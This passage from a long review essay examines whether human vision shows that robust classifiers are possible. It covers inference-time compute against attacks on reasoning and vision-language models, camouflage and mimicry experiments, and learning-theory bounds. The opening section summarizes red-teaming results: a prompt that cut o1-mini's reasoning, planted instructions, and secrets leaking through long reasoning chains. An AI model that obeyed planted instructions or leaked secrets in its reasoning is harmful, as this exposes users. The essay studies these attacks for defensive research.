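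Attackers can also target the extra computation itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the smaller model, o1-mini, reason less, so attacks succeeded more often. Models can also waste time in unproductive loops. At most levels of requested reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases. Giving a model more time helps on average, but a long chain of reasoning isn't a sign that the answer is safe.

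*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in 12 openly available models. The researchers controlled the amount of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when a model tried to stop early. One model, QwQ-32B, correctly ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a limit of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. Raising the limit hardly changed resistance to plainly harmful requests.

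The benefit can disappear if attackers can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a small chance p of revealing something that the attacker wants, such as a password. The chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They note that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password can use one that appears in the reasoning, but an attacker who wants the model to send an email may gain nothing if the reasoning only mentions sending it.

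### Machines that think for longer about images

The text results are weak evidence on whether extra computation can reproduce human robustness to altered pictures. A model can read a planted instruction and disregard it, but an attack on an image changes the information that reaches the model, possibly without leaving anything it could recognize as an attack.

Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-accepting version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard model. The alterations had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. This was a transfer attack, so it was weaker than one computed against o1 itself. More reasoning improved accuracy, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the highest level of reasoning shown reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also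 improved, so some of the gain may come from generally better recognition.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if a model can already make some sense of attacked images. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. Each model classified the 200 Attack-Bard photographs by choosing among 30 labels, first immediately, then after writing out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

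| Model | Unaltered, immediate | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

On attacked images, the researchers count the improvement from reasoning as statistically significant for FARE and Delta2 but not for LLaVA. Still, LLaVA gained 6.5 percentage points and FARE gained 9.5, which isn't a large difference with only 200 photographs. The difference between Delta2 and LLaVA is clearer, since Delta2 did better on attacked images without reasoning than LLaVA did with it. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem either. In a harder test with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter model only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

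The same team also used white-box attacks, in which the attacker tried to make a model misreport an object's color, shape or texture. They increased the model's computation by repeating an instruction that described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text over the image. At a very large ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, five repetitions increased the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 for LLaVA. Many attackers could easily run 63 steps, though, and repeating the correct answer is a poor substitute for thinking about a picture. In one case, the attacker got Delta2 to call a soccer ball a cube only by making the ball look like a cube, so it is debatable whether the model was mistaken.

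McDonald and colleagues let a reasoning model write thousands of tokens about each attacked photograph. This helped significantly only after they had given some adversarial training to its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. In a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the model with the robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times and named the insect correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one, and got the answer wrong.

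Models of this kind encode the picture once and then reason from the result, whereas in people, extra time allows recurrent processing to change the visual information itself. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports that this processing alters activity first in early visual areas and then in an area involved in recognizing objects. Extra computation could still make machine vision more robust despite the disappointing results on images, because the models may have been using it at the wrong stage.

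Engineers can also spend extra computation on the picture directly. In randomized smoothing, a network classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and chooses the most common answer. Zaremba and colleagues point out that designers of such methods need to know in advance roughly what changes an attacker might make, whereas extra reasoning doesn't depend on the type of attack.

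### Where the delay matters

The viewing time required for the first premise to hold depends on the picture. People are much more reliable with difficult pictures when they have at least 150 milliseconds to look, and sometimes they need a couple of seconds. But time doesn't fully explain human robustness, since people resist many distortions in a single glance, and some attacks still mislead them after a longer look.

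A machine that copied the brain's recurrent processing wouldn't necessarily take as long as a brain, because electronic circuits are faster than neurons. But it would have to do more computation on each picture than a feedforward network of similar size, which makes it harder to support the claim that robustness is achievable with practical resources (step 5).

At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 2 meters in 150 milliseconds and 28 meters in two seconds, so a system that needed two seconds to recognize a pedestrian in an odd pose would often be too late. A car's cameras get many views of the same scene, which helps with noise and unusual angles but less with a stop sign that someone has altered, because the alteration may appear in every frame.

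A website that checks uploaded pictures before publishing them has much more time. It can run a model for several seconds on every picture and for a few minutes on the doubtful ones. The main problem would be the computing bill, which attackers could increase by uploading pictures designed to make the model run longer.

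## The attackers that human vision evolved to resist

The last of the three objections is that robustness is always relative to a particular kind of attacker. Human vision evolved to cope with camouflage, mimicry and poor light, so success against these is little evidence that people would withstand an attack computed to fool them, however long they had to look.

Biologists think ecological threats shaped primate vision. Passing clouds and shade change the blue-yellow contrast of a scene more than its red-green contrast. *Shining a light on camouflage evolution* (Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko, 2026) mentions this as one possible reason primates use red-green differences to detect camouflaged predators.

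### Goals, knowledge, permitted changes and tries

The table compares the threat models of a camouflaged prey animal, a human forger and a white-box attacker.

| | Prey animal | Forger | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To go unnoticed, or to delay detection | To make someone accept a fake | To cause any error, or a chosen one |
| Knowledge | None, though its ancestors escaped earlier predators | The forger's own eyes, and what examiners check | Every parameter of the network |
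| Permitted changes | Body color, shape and posture | Whatever ink, paint and paper allow | Every pixel value, within a budget |
| Tries | One per animal, many per species | A few, with a risk of arrest | As many as computing time allows |

The prey animal has the easiest goal. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) cites a survey that found camouflage need not be perfect, because even a small increase in a predator's search time gives enough advantage to drive evolution. In a robustness test, by contrast, an attack succeeds only if the final answer is wrong.

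Forgers know more about their target than the table suggests. They can check each draft with their own visual system, which is much closer to the victim's than any network is. This amounts to a transfer attack with an excellent substitute for the target. People have therefore faced some capable attackers, but forgers work slowly and can make only the changes their tools allow.

The changes available to an animal and to a white-box attacker overlap very little, so resisting one kind doesn't imply resisting the other. Borji points out that people barely notice a slight rotation or shift of a picture, although the change can be large when measured by a norm. When a moth turns a few degrees on a tree trunk, the change in its image may exceed the budget of an ordinary robustness test. But no moth could grow a pattern that shifts each pixel of a predator's view by a precisely calculated amount.

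### Camouflage, mimicry and supernormal stimuli

Camouflage mainly attacks detection. Wichmann and Geirhos compare people and networks on core object recognition, which they define as quickly assigning an object to an everyday category such as cat or car. A bird that overlooks a moth on bark never reaches the step of categorizing it, so a visual system's success or failure against camouflage is only indirect evidence of how well it categorizes objects.

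Some animals match the colors of their background. Others have disruptive markings, whose false edges break up the animal's outline, or countershading, a gradient from a dark back to a pale belly that cancels out natural shading. When Hancock and colleagues had people search for artificial targets, color match best predicted how long a target went undetected, followed by edge disruption. Wichmann and Geirhos expect people's reliance on outlines to protect them from tiny changes to pixel values, but disruptive markings exploit that same reliance.

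Mimicry is closer to a targeted attack, because a mimic benefits if the predator mistakes it for one particular thing. Many hoverflies are harmless but look like wasps. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, made mimics more accurate than any hoverfly by blending 3D scans of flies and wasps. They attached the printed insects to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge. Dishes with a fly or a mimic on the lid contained a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty.

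Wild great tits trained for three weeks on plain flies and wasps before they saw any mimics. After about ten more days, they were opening every kind of mimic before they opened the wasps, even mimics that were 75% wasp. They were worse at this in another experiment, where the mimics were blends and exaggerations of two wasp species. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the task was so hard that the birds were less motivated. Some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, were also worse at telling mimics from wasps.

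The birds lost only a little time when they made mistakes, whereas a real wasp can sting. A bird might see the difference between a hoverfly and a wasp and still leave the hoverfly alone because the meal isn't worth the risk. Taylor and colleagues think motivation may be a better explanation than a lack of ability for why birds avoid poor mimics.

Supernormal stimuli are exaggerated signals that animals respond to more strongly than to natural ones. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes classic experiments in which herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one, and adult gulls preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" of the wrong color. The paper also reports that young rockfish strongly and aggressively approached the fluorescent lures of a jellyfish, which fits the same pattern.

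These responses are good evidence for the objection. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in snail shells, explains how they could arise. If slightly exaggerated signals are usually worth preferring, and animals rarely meet extremely exaggerated ones, a preference for the extreme does almost no harm. A gull's preference for larger eggs usually serves it well among natural eggs, but nothing has made that preference reliable for other objects, such as a giant cube provided by an experimenter.

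Exaggeration doesn't always work, though. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that recorded begging calls of cuckoo chicks did not make barn swallows feed their young more often, and that males fed them less.

### Algorithms that evolve hidden targets

An experimenter can imitate natural selection with a genetic algorithm. A string of numbers, the "genes", determines the pattern on each target. Observers search for the targets, and the algorithm favors those that are hardest to find. It combines their genes and adds random mutations to produce a new generation. The algorithm needs only the observers' responses, so researchers can use it with living animals.

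In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) had four hand-reared blue jays hunt digital moths, which were small gray triangles on a speckled background. Each day, the jays searched for 200 moths, one at a time, and half of all trials showed no moth. A jay that pecked a moth received a food pellet. Overlooked moths were 2.5 times as likely to reproduce as the average detected moth, and among detected moths, those that took longer to find were more likely to reproduce. Bond and Kamil ran this process three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

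A camouflage index compared the shades of gray in a moth with those in the background. The index rose from 0.47 to an average of 0.60. It rose significantly less in control populations that no jay had hunted. The moths' new patterns were harder to see, since the jays found 92% of the least camouflaged moths and 76% of the most camouflaged.

The jays' average accuracy nevertheless stayed almost constant within each run, and it increased from one run to the next. They seem to have adjusted how they searched, because they found well-camouflaged moths more accurately and quickly when the other moths were well camouflaged too. Since both the jays and the moths were changing, testing the jays only on the first day would have underestimated how well they could do later.

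The moths also became more varied. Among the best-camouflaged moths, the jays were more likely to miss one that looked unlike the last one they had found. This suggests that they were searching for particular features and overlooking others, which gave unusual moths an advantage. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, one new type of moth drove all the other types to extinction because the jays hardly ever found it, despite their experience with familiar camouflage.

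Reynolds built a similar game in 2011 with a human player. Each screen showed ten camouflaged disks on a photograph, and the player removed the five most conspicuous. This continued for about 2,000 rounds. Later projects used many more people:

- Hughes, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of patterning during movement in a large-scale citizen science game*, asked visitors to the Eden Project, an attraction in Cornwall, to tap moving rectangles on a touchscreen. The algorithm favored rectangles that took longer to catch.
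- Hancock and Troscianko (2022), in *CamoEvo*, released software that lets other researchers run such experiments. In their demonstration, volunteers searched for stationary triangles on photographs of natural habitats.
- Hancock and colleagues used a version of that software to evolve 84 populations of round targets in 28 habitats, under direct light, diffuse light or a mixture.

Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024), in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, used the method outdoors. They hid food under small printed shells on trays of gravel and recorded the order in which wild birds turned the shells over. The main predators were crows in the first run, which ended early when they stopped visiting, and a robin in the second.

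| Experiment | Observers | Generations | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Kamil | 4 blue jays | 100 | Accuracy almost constant while camouflage improved |
| Hughes and colleagues | About 75,000 people | 45 to 89 | Fastest targets took about 170 ms longer to catch after 10 generations (30 ms in a simulated control) |
| Hancock and Troscianko | Volunteers | 15 | Search times rose on all three backgrounds |
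| Briolat and colleagues | Wild birds | 11 and 16 | Not measured directly, but patterns matched the gravel slightly better |
| Hancock and colleagues | 1,764 players | 20 | Median survival time rose from 649 to 1,026 ms |

In the experiments with people, the targets evolved to evade them for only a fraction of a second longer. Players in the last experiment had 15 seconds to find each target, and they ran out of time only 312 times out of 42,336. Nineteen of the 84 populations didn't become significantly harder to find, mostly on plain backgrounds. Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether bold stripes make a moving target harder to catch, but their rectangles evolved to lose their patterns and match the background.

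These results suggest that human vision copes well with camouflage when people know that a target is present and have time to search. They are weak evidence about how it would cope with stronger optimizers. Each population in the experiment by Hancock and colleagues had 24 targets and went through 21 rounds of play, so the algorithm learned from only 504 presentations. About three dozen genes controlled the pattern, whereas a white-box attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a standard test image.

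The difference between natural and computed attacks isn't always clear. In *Butterfly wing patterns in flight create powerful illusory motion cues* (2026), Hancock, Briolat and colleagues evolved 57,600 wing patterns against a mathematical model of how animals detect motion. Patterns selected to hide the butterfly's forward movement became more like those of real European butterflies. The researchers also asked 100 people to strike at moving images of five real species. The center of people's strikes shifted by about 38% of a body length between the least and most confusing species.

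Natural selection may therefore have produced something like the result of an attack computed on a model of vision. If the patterns evolved to confuse birds, their effect on people is also a natural example of a transfer attack. The effect was modest, since people misjudged the butterfly's position but presumably still saw a butterfly.

### From "never attacked this way" to "not robust"

A perceiver can resist a threat it has never met if the ability comes as a by-product of something else. For example, people can cope with uniform noise, which they had presumably never practiced on. So people aren't necessarily vulnerable to computed attacks just because evolution never prepared them for any, though the objection is sometimes taken to imply that they are.

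Human vision plausibly resists very small changes in brightness as a by-product of its evolution. Borji argues that people never needed to judge the exact brightness of a pixel, just as they never needed to judge the exact temperature of water with a finger, so vision relies on relative differences and contrast. An attacker gains less by slightly changing exact values if the perceiver ignores them. This is only a partial defense, however, because an attacker can combine many small changes into a pattern that alters contrast.

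Some untested perceivers have turned out to be vulnerable. Gulls had no experience of giant cubical eggs, and Bond and Kamil's jays had no experience of the moth that took over the population. A history without attacks therefore doesn't settle whether a perceiver is robust, but it removes one reason to expect robustness, which is that natural selection would have corrected a serious weakness.

Experiments have to settle the matter, and their value depends on how likely an attack is to find a weakness that exists. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that people have a certain weakness, and let q be the chance that the attack would reveal it. If the attack fails, the probability becomes

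P(weakness | failed attack) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the probability p that the weakness exists is 50%. If a strong attack that would reveal the weakness 80% of the time fails, the probability falls to about 17%. If a weak attack with only a 10% chance of revealing it fails, the probability falls to about 47%, so the failure is almost no evidence that the weakness is absent.

Attacks computed on ordinary networks were a weak test of human vision, since Gaziv and colleagues misled people far more often with images from an adversarially trained network. Those images are a better test but still a partial one, because experimenters can't compute gradients from a brain. Some of the images may also have changed enough to show a different animal, in which case naming that animal was not an error.

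People have now faced an optimizer that adjusts every pixel, although it was optimizing against a rough substitute for their vision. It succeeded when it made large changes. With the smaller changes used in most network tests, attacks have so far had only weak effects on people's choices, but stronger attacks might do better. The first premise of the argument from human vision is plausible for changes this small, but the evolutionary record adds little support to it.

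### Machines in the same physical world

One reply to the objection is that many machines operate in the same physical world as people. A car has to detect pedestrians in rain and at dusk, and a warehouse robot has to find boxes that are partly hidden or the same color as the floor. Human-level robustness to ecological threats might be all the robustness such machines need.

The physical world also makes deliberate attacks harder, because an altered object has to look right from many distances and angles, and under different lighting. In the lighting experiment on artificial camouflage by Hancock and colleagues, 9 of the 28 populations that had to hide under both direct and diffuse light failed to become harder to find, compared with 4 of 28 under direct light alone and 6 of 28 under diffuse light alone. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that an attack is harder to design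 when it must work in changing conditions.

However, attackers in the physical world don't have to use ecological methods. Borji gives the example of a sticker that makes a network label a picture of a banana a toaster when the sticker is placed next to the banana. An attacker can design such a sticker on a computer and print it. Most people would see a banana beside a strange sticker, which suggests that a machine could learn to ignore the sticker too. But the sticker was designed to fool a network, so its failure to fool people doesn't show that no sticker could fool them.

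The reply is therefore strongest for threats that weren't designed by an optimizer, such as shadows, dirt, poor light and clumsy tampering. For those threats, it doesn't matter that evolution never tested people against one. A car maker worried about pedestrians in dark clothing can learn from human vision even if a white-box attack on a brain would succeed.

The comparison with human vision fails for machines that accept digital files. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can set every pixel value directly, without interference from a camera, the viewing angle or the weather, whereas prey could never directly control the image on a predator's retina. The change doesn't even have to be subtle if nobody looks at the picture. Borji describes a face-verification system that processes millions of images, where having a person check each one would defeat the purpose of automation.

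Copying also makes classifiers easier to attack. Predators of the same species differ from each other, and two of Bond and Kamil's four jays were consistently more accurate than the others, so a moth that escaped one bird might not have escaped the next. But copies of a classifier have identical parameters, so a file that fools one will normally fool them all. Attackers who obtain a copy can practice on it in private and use only the attack that works, whereas a moth has to test its camouflage on a real predator.

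The largest difference may be that attempts can be automated. In the experiment by Hancock and colleagues, targets escaped detection about 0.74% of the time. An animal with those odds would almost certainly be found, but an attacker who could make independent attempts with the same odds would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 99.9% chance in 1,000. Failed attempts do the attacker little harm unless someone is watching for them.

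Automation also gives the attacker far more information. Visitors to the Eden Project took about eight months to catch 1.55 million of Hughes and colleagues' targets. At 1,000 pictures a second, a network could classify that many in 26 minutes. The attacker could use each result to choose the next picture, as the genetic algorithms did with people's responses.

Living predators learn during such a contest, as the jays and great tits did, whereas a classifier with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Machines can also keep learning. In Reynolds's later simulation, 40 neural networks learn as they hunt a population of 400 camouflaged disks. A network that finds prey in fewer than 40% of its last 20 attempts may "starve", and the offspring of other networks replace it. Both populations tend to improve over time, but the networks face only a few new disks in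 each round, a much slower attack than a computer could run against an online classifier.

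## Whether a robust classifier that exists can be learned

If people withstand some class of attacks, a machine that withstands them is possible. Step 5 claims that engineers can build such a machine, but to do that they must first find it. They usually search by learning, which means using labeled examples to choose one classifier from a huge number of candidates. The search can fail for lack of examples or computing time. Learning theorists have found that learning a robust classifier takes surprisingly few extra examples but can take an infeasible amount of computation.

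### Five explanations for fragile classifiers

Bubeck and colleagues proposed four explanations for why attackers can fool every known classifier. There may be no robust classifier, learning one may take too much data, learning one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Later in 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues added a fifth in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, that a robust classifier may exist but take too long to give an answer. Degwekar and colleagues treat all five as possible "worlds" and look for tasks that belong to each.

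| Explanation | What human vision suggests | A task for which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Probably false | Classifying images from a generator that doesn't stretch distances much |
| One exists but is too slow to run | Probably false | Telling certain computer-generated strings from random ones |
| A fast one exists, but learning it takes too much data | Leaves it open | Separating two clusters of points, which takes more data to do robustly |
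| There is enough data, but finding it takes too much computation | Leaves it open | Tasks that depend on a secret key |
| An efficient learning algorithm exists, but nobody has found it | Leaves it open | Unknown |

Human vision is evidence against the first two explanations, at least for the attacks that people withstand, because people can name objects correctly in a fraction of a second.

Theorists call a classifier efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The brain has only one size, so it can't show how running time grows. But engineers mostly need to classify pictures of ordinary size, which the brain can do.

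The other three explanations are about the search for a classifier, so they remain open.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that for any classifier of n-by-n pictures, changing a number of pixels proportional to n can change the label of most pictures in every class but one. The paper applies this limit to people, whose answers can change when someone adds a line drawing to a picture. Bubeck and colleagues responded to an earlier theorem of this kind by arguing that human performance counts against its assumptions. That argument has less force here because Dai and Gifford make no assumptions about natural images and count every possible picture, most of which look like static.

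### Few examples are enough if computation is unlimited

Suppose that a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited computing time can find one that is nearly as robust from relatively few examples. For each candidate, the learner checks how many training examples an attacker could change, within the budget, so that the candidate gets them wrong. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest error rate. For a task with two classes, the number of examples it needs from each class is roughly

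n = C × (δ + δ′) / δ′² × ln |F|

where |F| is the number of candidates, δ is the robust classifier's error rate under attack, δ′ is the extra error that the learner will accept, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates because examples eliminate bad candidates quickly. A candidate that fails on 20% of attacked images has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of getting 100 of them right in a row. Another 100 examples reduce that chance by the same factor, so doubling the number of examples squares the number of candidates the learner can handle.

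If a network has a million parameters, each stored in 8 bits, there are 2^8,000,000 possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. If δ and δ′ are both 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 0.1/0.0025, or 40. The learner therefore needs about 222 million examples of each class, multiplied by the unknown constant C. It would then have at least a two in three chance of finding a network that fails on no more than 10% of images under attack.

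That is a lot of data but not an absurd amount, since Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on as many as 100 million pictures. However, the theorem assumes that one of the candidates is robust, and human vision is no evidence that a network can be robust with only a million parameters. If robustness takes a billion parameters, the learner needs a thousand times as many examples.

The computation is infeasible because the learner has to test every possible network, and the number of possible networks has about 2.4 million digits. Testing even one network exactly would require finding the worst permitted change to each training image.

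Robust learning can still take more data than ordinary learning. In a task by Schmidt and colleagues, discussed by Bubeck and colleagues, the examples form two clusters of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a robust one requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d. For a picture with 150,528 values, √d is about 388. Bubeck and colleagues show that a number proportional to d is always enough for this task.

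Two papers from 2026 largely settle how much data robust learning needs in the worst case. They measure the variety of the candidates by their VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible combination. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the best earlier bound grew exponentially. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result, along with an equally tight bound for tasks where no candidate is perfectly robust.

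These bounds match those for ordinary learning up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. They don't conflict with the two-cluster example, because they apply to the hardest data for a given set of candidates. Ordinary learning can need far fewer examples on easier data, and robust learning may not benefit as much.

On some tasks, a learner that trains a single robust classifier can fail no matter how much data it has. Both new methods instead train many classifiers, each on a random selection of the examples, and give the majority's answer. An attacker can then succeed only by finding one change that fools at least half of the classifiers.

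Training so many classifiers takes more computation. Montasser proves that for some sets of candidates with VC dimension d, a learner that uses a ready-made robust training procedure has to run it at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, no matter how many examples it has. For d = 20, that is about 2.1 million runs. The number is much smaller for many natural sets of candidates. But the proof counts each run as one step and assumes that the run finds the best candidate, which adversarial training only approximates in practice.

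### Robust classifiers that depend on a secret key

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of bits, called a seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Bubeck and colleagues use one in their follow-up paper to construct a task for which a robust classifier exists but is too slow to run. One class consists of random strings of n bits, and the other of the generator's outputs from seeds of n/2 bits.

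With n = 200, only 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings are outputs, so almost every random string differs from all of them in many places. A classifier that compares its input with every output could therefore still give the right answer after an attacker had changed several bits, but it might have to make 2^100 comparisons.

Some generators have a secret key that makes their outputs easy to recognize. In the same paper's main example, the key is the pair of prime factors of a large number. Anyone who knows the factors can classify the strings quickly, but a learner without them can do little better than guess unless it can break a standard assumption in cryptography. A number of examples proportional to the length of the key contains enough information to identify it, so the obstacle is the computation needed to extract that information.

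Degwekar and colleagues point out that the fast method in this example works only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. They construct a task that allows much larger changes:

1. Each example starts with a random string and one extra bit. A secret key determines the correct extra bit for each string, but the correct bits look random to anyone without the key.
2. Examples in one class have the correct bit, and examples in the other class have the opposite bit.
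3. An error-correcting code adds redundancy, so that a reader can recover the string and the extra bit even if an attacker changes an eighth of the encoded message.
4. A plain 0 or 1 at the front of each example gives away the class.

An ordinary classifier is very easy to learn because it only has to read the first bit, but an attacker can defeat it by changing that bit. A robust classifier, which could tolerate 100 changes in an 800-bit message, has to ignore the first bit, decode the rest and check whether the extra bit is correct. Anyone with the key can do this quickly, but no efficient learner can discover how from examples.

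Someone who watched a key holder classify attacked examples would have proof that a fast and robust classifier is possible, but this wouldn't help them build one. Even if they chose the examples for the key holder to classify, the correct bits for new strings would still look random to them. If evolution had put something like a key into the brain, people would recognize attacked images as well as they do now, but engineers might still be unable to learn the skill from labeled pictures. Reading the key directly would solve the problem, which is the best theoretical reason to copy the brain's mechanism instead of only learning from people's answers.

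An earlier task by Bubeck and colleagues needs no cryptographic assumption, but it rules out only methods that learn from averages over many examples. These include gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. The two classes differ in only a few hidden directions, and their averages are almost identical to those of random noise. Each example also includes a number that identifies its class, but the difference between classes is small enough for an attacker to erase. The number of averages that a robust learner needs therefore grows exponentially with some power of the number of dimensions.

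### Whether natural images could be this hard

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a task has a fast, robust classifier but no efficient learner can find one, the task can be used to build cryptography. Suppose an attacker alters examples from both classes. The robust classifier can still separate the altered examples, so the two groups must be different, but no efficient learner can tell them apart. Any such pair can be used to build a one-way function, by a known theorem. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and such functions are the basis of secret-key encryption. If the task has certain further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the key holder can read it.

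They would find it "very surprising" if classifying natural images produced a new encryption scheme. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn one, which researchers haven't discovered yet.

They caution that their proof uses "hard to learn" in a strict sense, which requires one efficient attacker that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Real attackers usually compute their changes for a particular network, and the best networks can still classify most attacked images correctly. Robust image classification could therefore be hard in the everyday sense without providing a way to build cryptography.

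An algorithm that is efficient in theory may also be too slow to run. If its running time grew with the tenth power of the number of values in a picture, theorists would call it efficient, but it would take about 10^52 steps on a standard test image. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that their five categories are too coarse to capture such differences in running time.

Still, the known hard tasks are poor models of vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about a related theorem on neural networks, whose hard cases don't resemble natural images or language. Bubeck and colleagues regard a hardness proof for natural data as the most important missing evidence for their view. Such a proof would be difficult to produce, partly because researchers don't agree on how to describe natural images mathematically. The optimistic reading seems more plausible than the idea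 that photographs conceal a cryptographic key, but it is an unproven intuition about images.

Computational limits can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which each example has a digital signature, a short code that is infeasible to forge. The classifier rejects any example whose signature doesn't match. Small changes that would fool the classifier exist, but an attacker has to forge a signature to find one.

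Human vision could be robust in a similar, weaker sense if images that would fool people exist but are too hard to find. A software copy of human vision with readable parameters might then lose some of that protection.

### When robust learning takes no more computation than ordinary learning

Some recent results are more encouraging. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, studied tasks where a flat boundary separates the two classes as well as possible. The usual method fits a polynomial to the data, but its boundary can have so many folds that a large share of inputs lie close to it, where small changes can alter their labels. A flat boundary would have been robust. Lange and Vasilyan restrict the polynomial, then correct the remaining fragile points by checking how the classifier labels nearby inputs. Their method takes about as long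 as the usual one.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extend this to boundaries of any shape, as long as few examples lie close to them. They require that for every distance r,

P[ an example lies within r of the boundary ] ≤ K r

where a smaller K means a more robust classifier. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, their algorithm finds a classifier with nearly the best accuracy possible under this condition, and with a similar degree of robustness. When K r is no larger than about ε, the extra error that the learner accepts, the running time is roughly

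d^(K²/ε²)

where d is the number of dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches ordinary learning.

The main difficulty was that finding the worst change to an input can be infeasible even for a polynomial. Lange and colleagues avoid that search by fitting a function Q(x, a), where x is the input and a stands for a distance, under the condition

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

This means that moving the input a small distance can't raise Q more than increasing a by the same amount does. Q(x, r) is therefore at least as high as any value an attacker with budget r can reach from Q(x, 0), and Q(x, −r) is at least as low. By keeping these two limits close together for most inputs, the algorithm makes the classifier robust without computing any attacks. In practice, it enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the result.

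These results show that robust learning doesn't always take more computation than ordinary learning, but ordinary learning with the same guarantees already takes a great deal. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 150,528, the formula gives about 10^518 steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 would take 10^30. The larger figure leaves out constants and covers the hardest cases, so it isn't a forecast, and networks learn to classify ordinary photographs with far less computation. The result also may not apply to photographs, because data that follow a bell curve in every direction look like static. Lange and colleagues write that robust learning for large modern systems "remains far from reach".

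### The price of the human search

Evolution and learning in childhood together produced human vision, which withstands at least some adversarial attacks, so it is possible to find a system that does. Whether engineers could carry out a similar search depends on the resources it would require, and nobody knows how large those are.

The amount of data in a childhood is the easiest part to estimate. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day and looks at a new spot four times a second takes about 74 million glances a year, or 740 million in ten years. This is more than the 222 million examples per class in the earlier calculation, but the two numbers aren't really comparable, because successive glances often show nearly the same scene and few come with a label. The child also starts with a visual system that evolution has already prepared, so childhood doesn't show how much data a learner starting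 from nothing would need.

The computation is much harder to estimate. For childhood, researchers would have to decide how many arithmetic operations correspond to the activity of a neuron, and how much of the brain's activity helps it learn to see robustly. For evolution, they would have to estimate how many animals lived and died with slightly different visual systems, and how much computation it would take to simulate each animal's life in enough detail for its survival to depend on what it saw.

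A full simulation of evolution would probably be wasteful, because natural selection also shaped digestion, immunity and everything else that keeps an animal alive. A search aimed only at vision could need far less computation. But evolution may have produced robust vision by luck, in which case repeating the search could take much longer than the original. Luck would be a less likely explanation if several lineages that evolved vision separately showed the same robustness. However, the experiments by Gaziv, Guo and their colleagues tested only people and monkeys, which inherited much of their visual system from common ancestors.

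The hardness theorems mostly assume a learner that sees only labeled examples, or averages over them. Engineers can also use video, record from brains, or design learning algorithms around known facts about light and objects. Any of these might make the search much shorter than evolution's, but we can't tell how much shorter from the fact that people can see.

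## Results from training and designing machines toward human robustness

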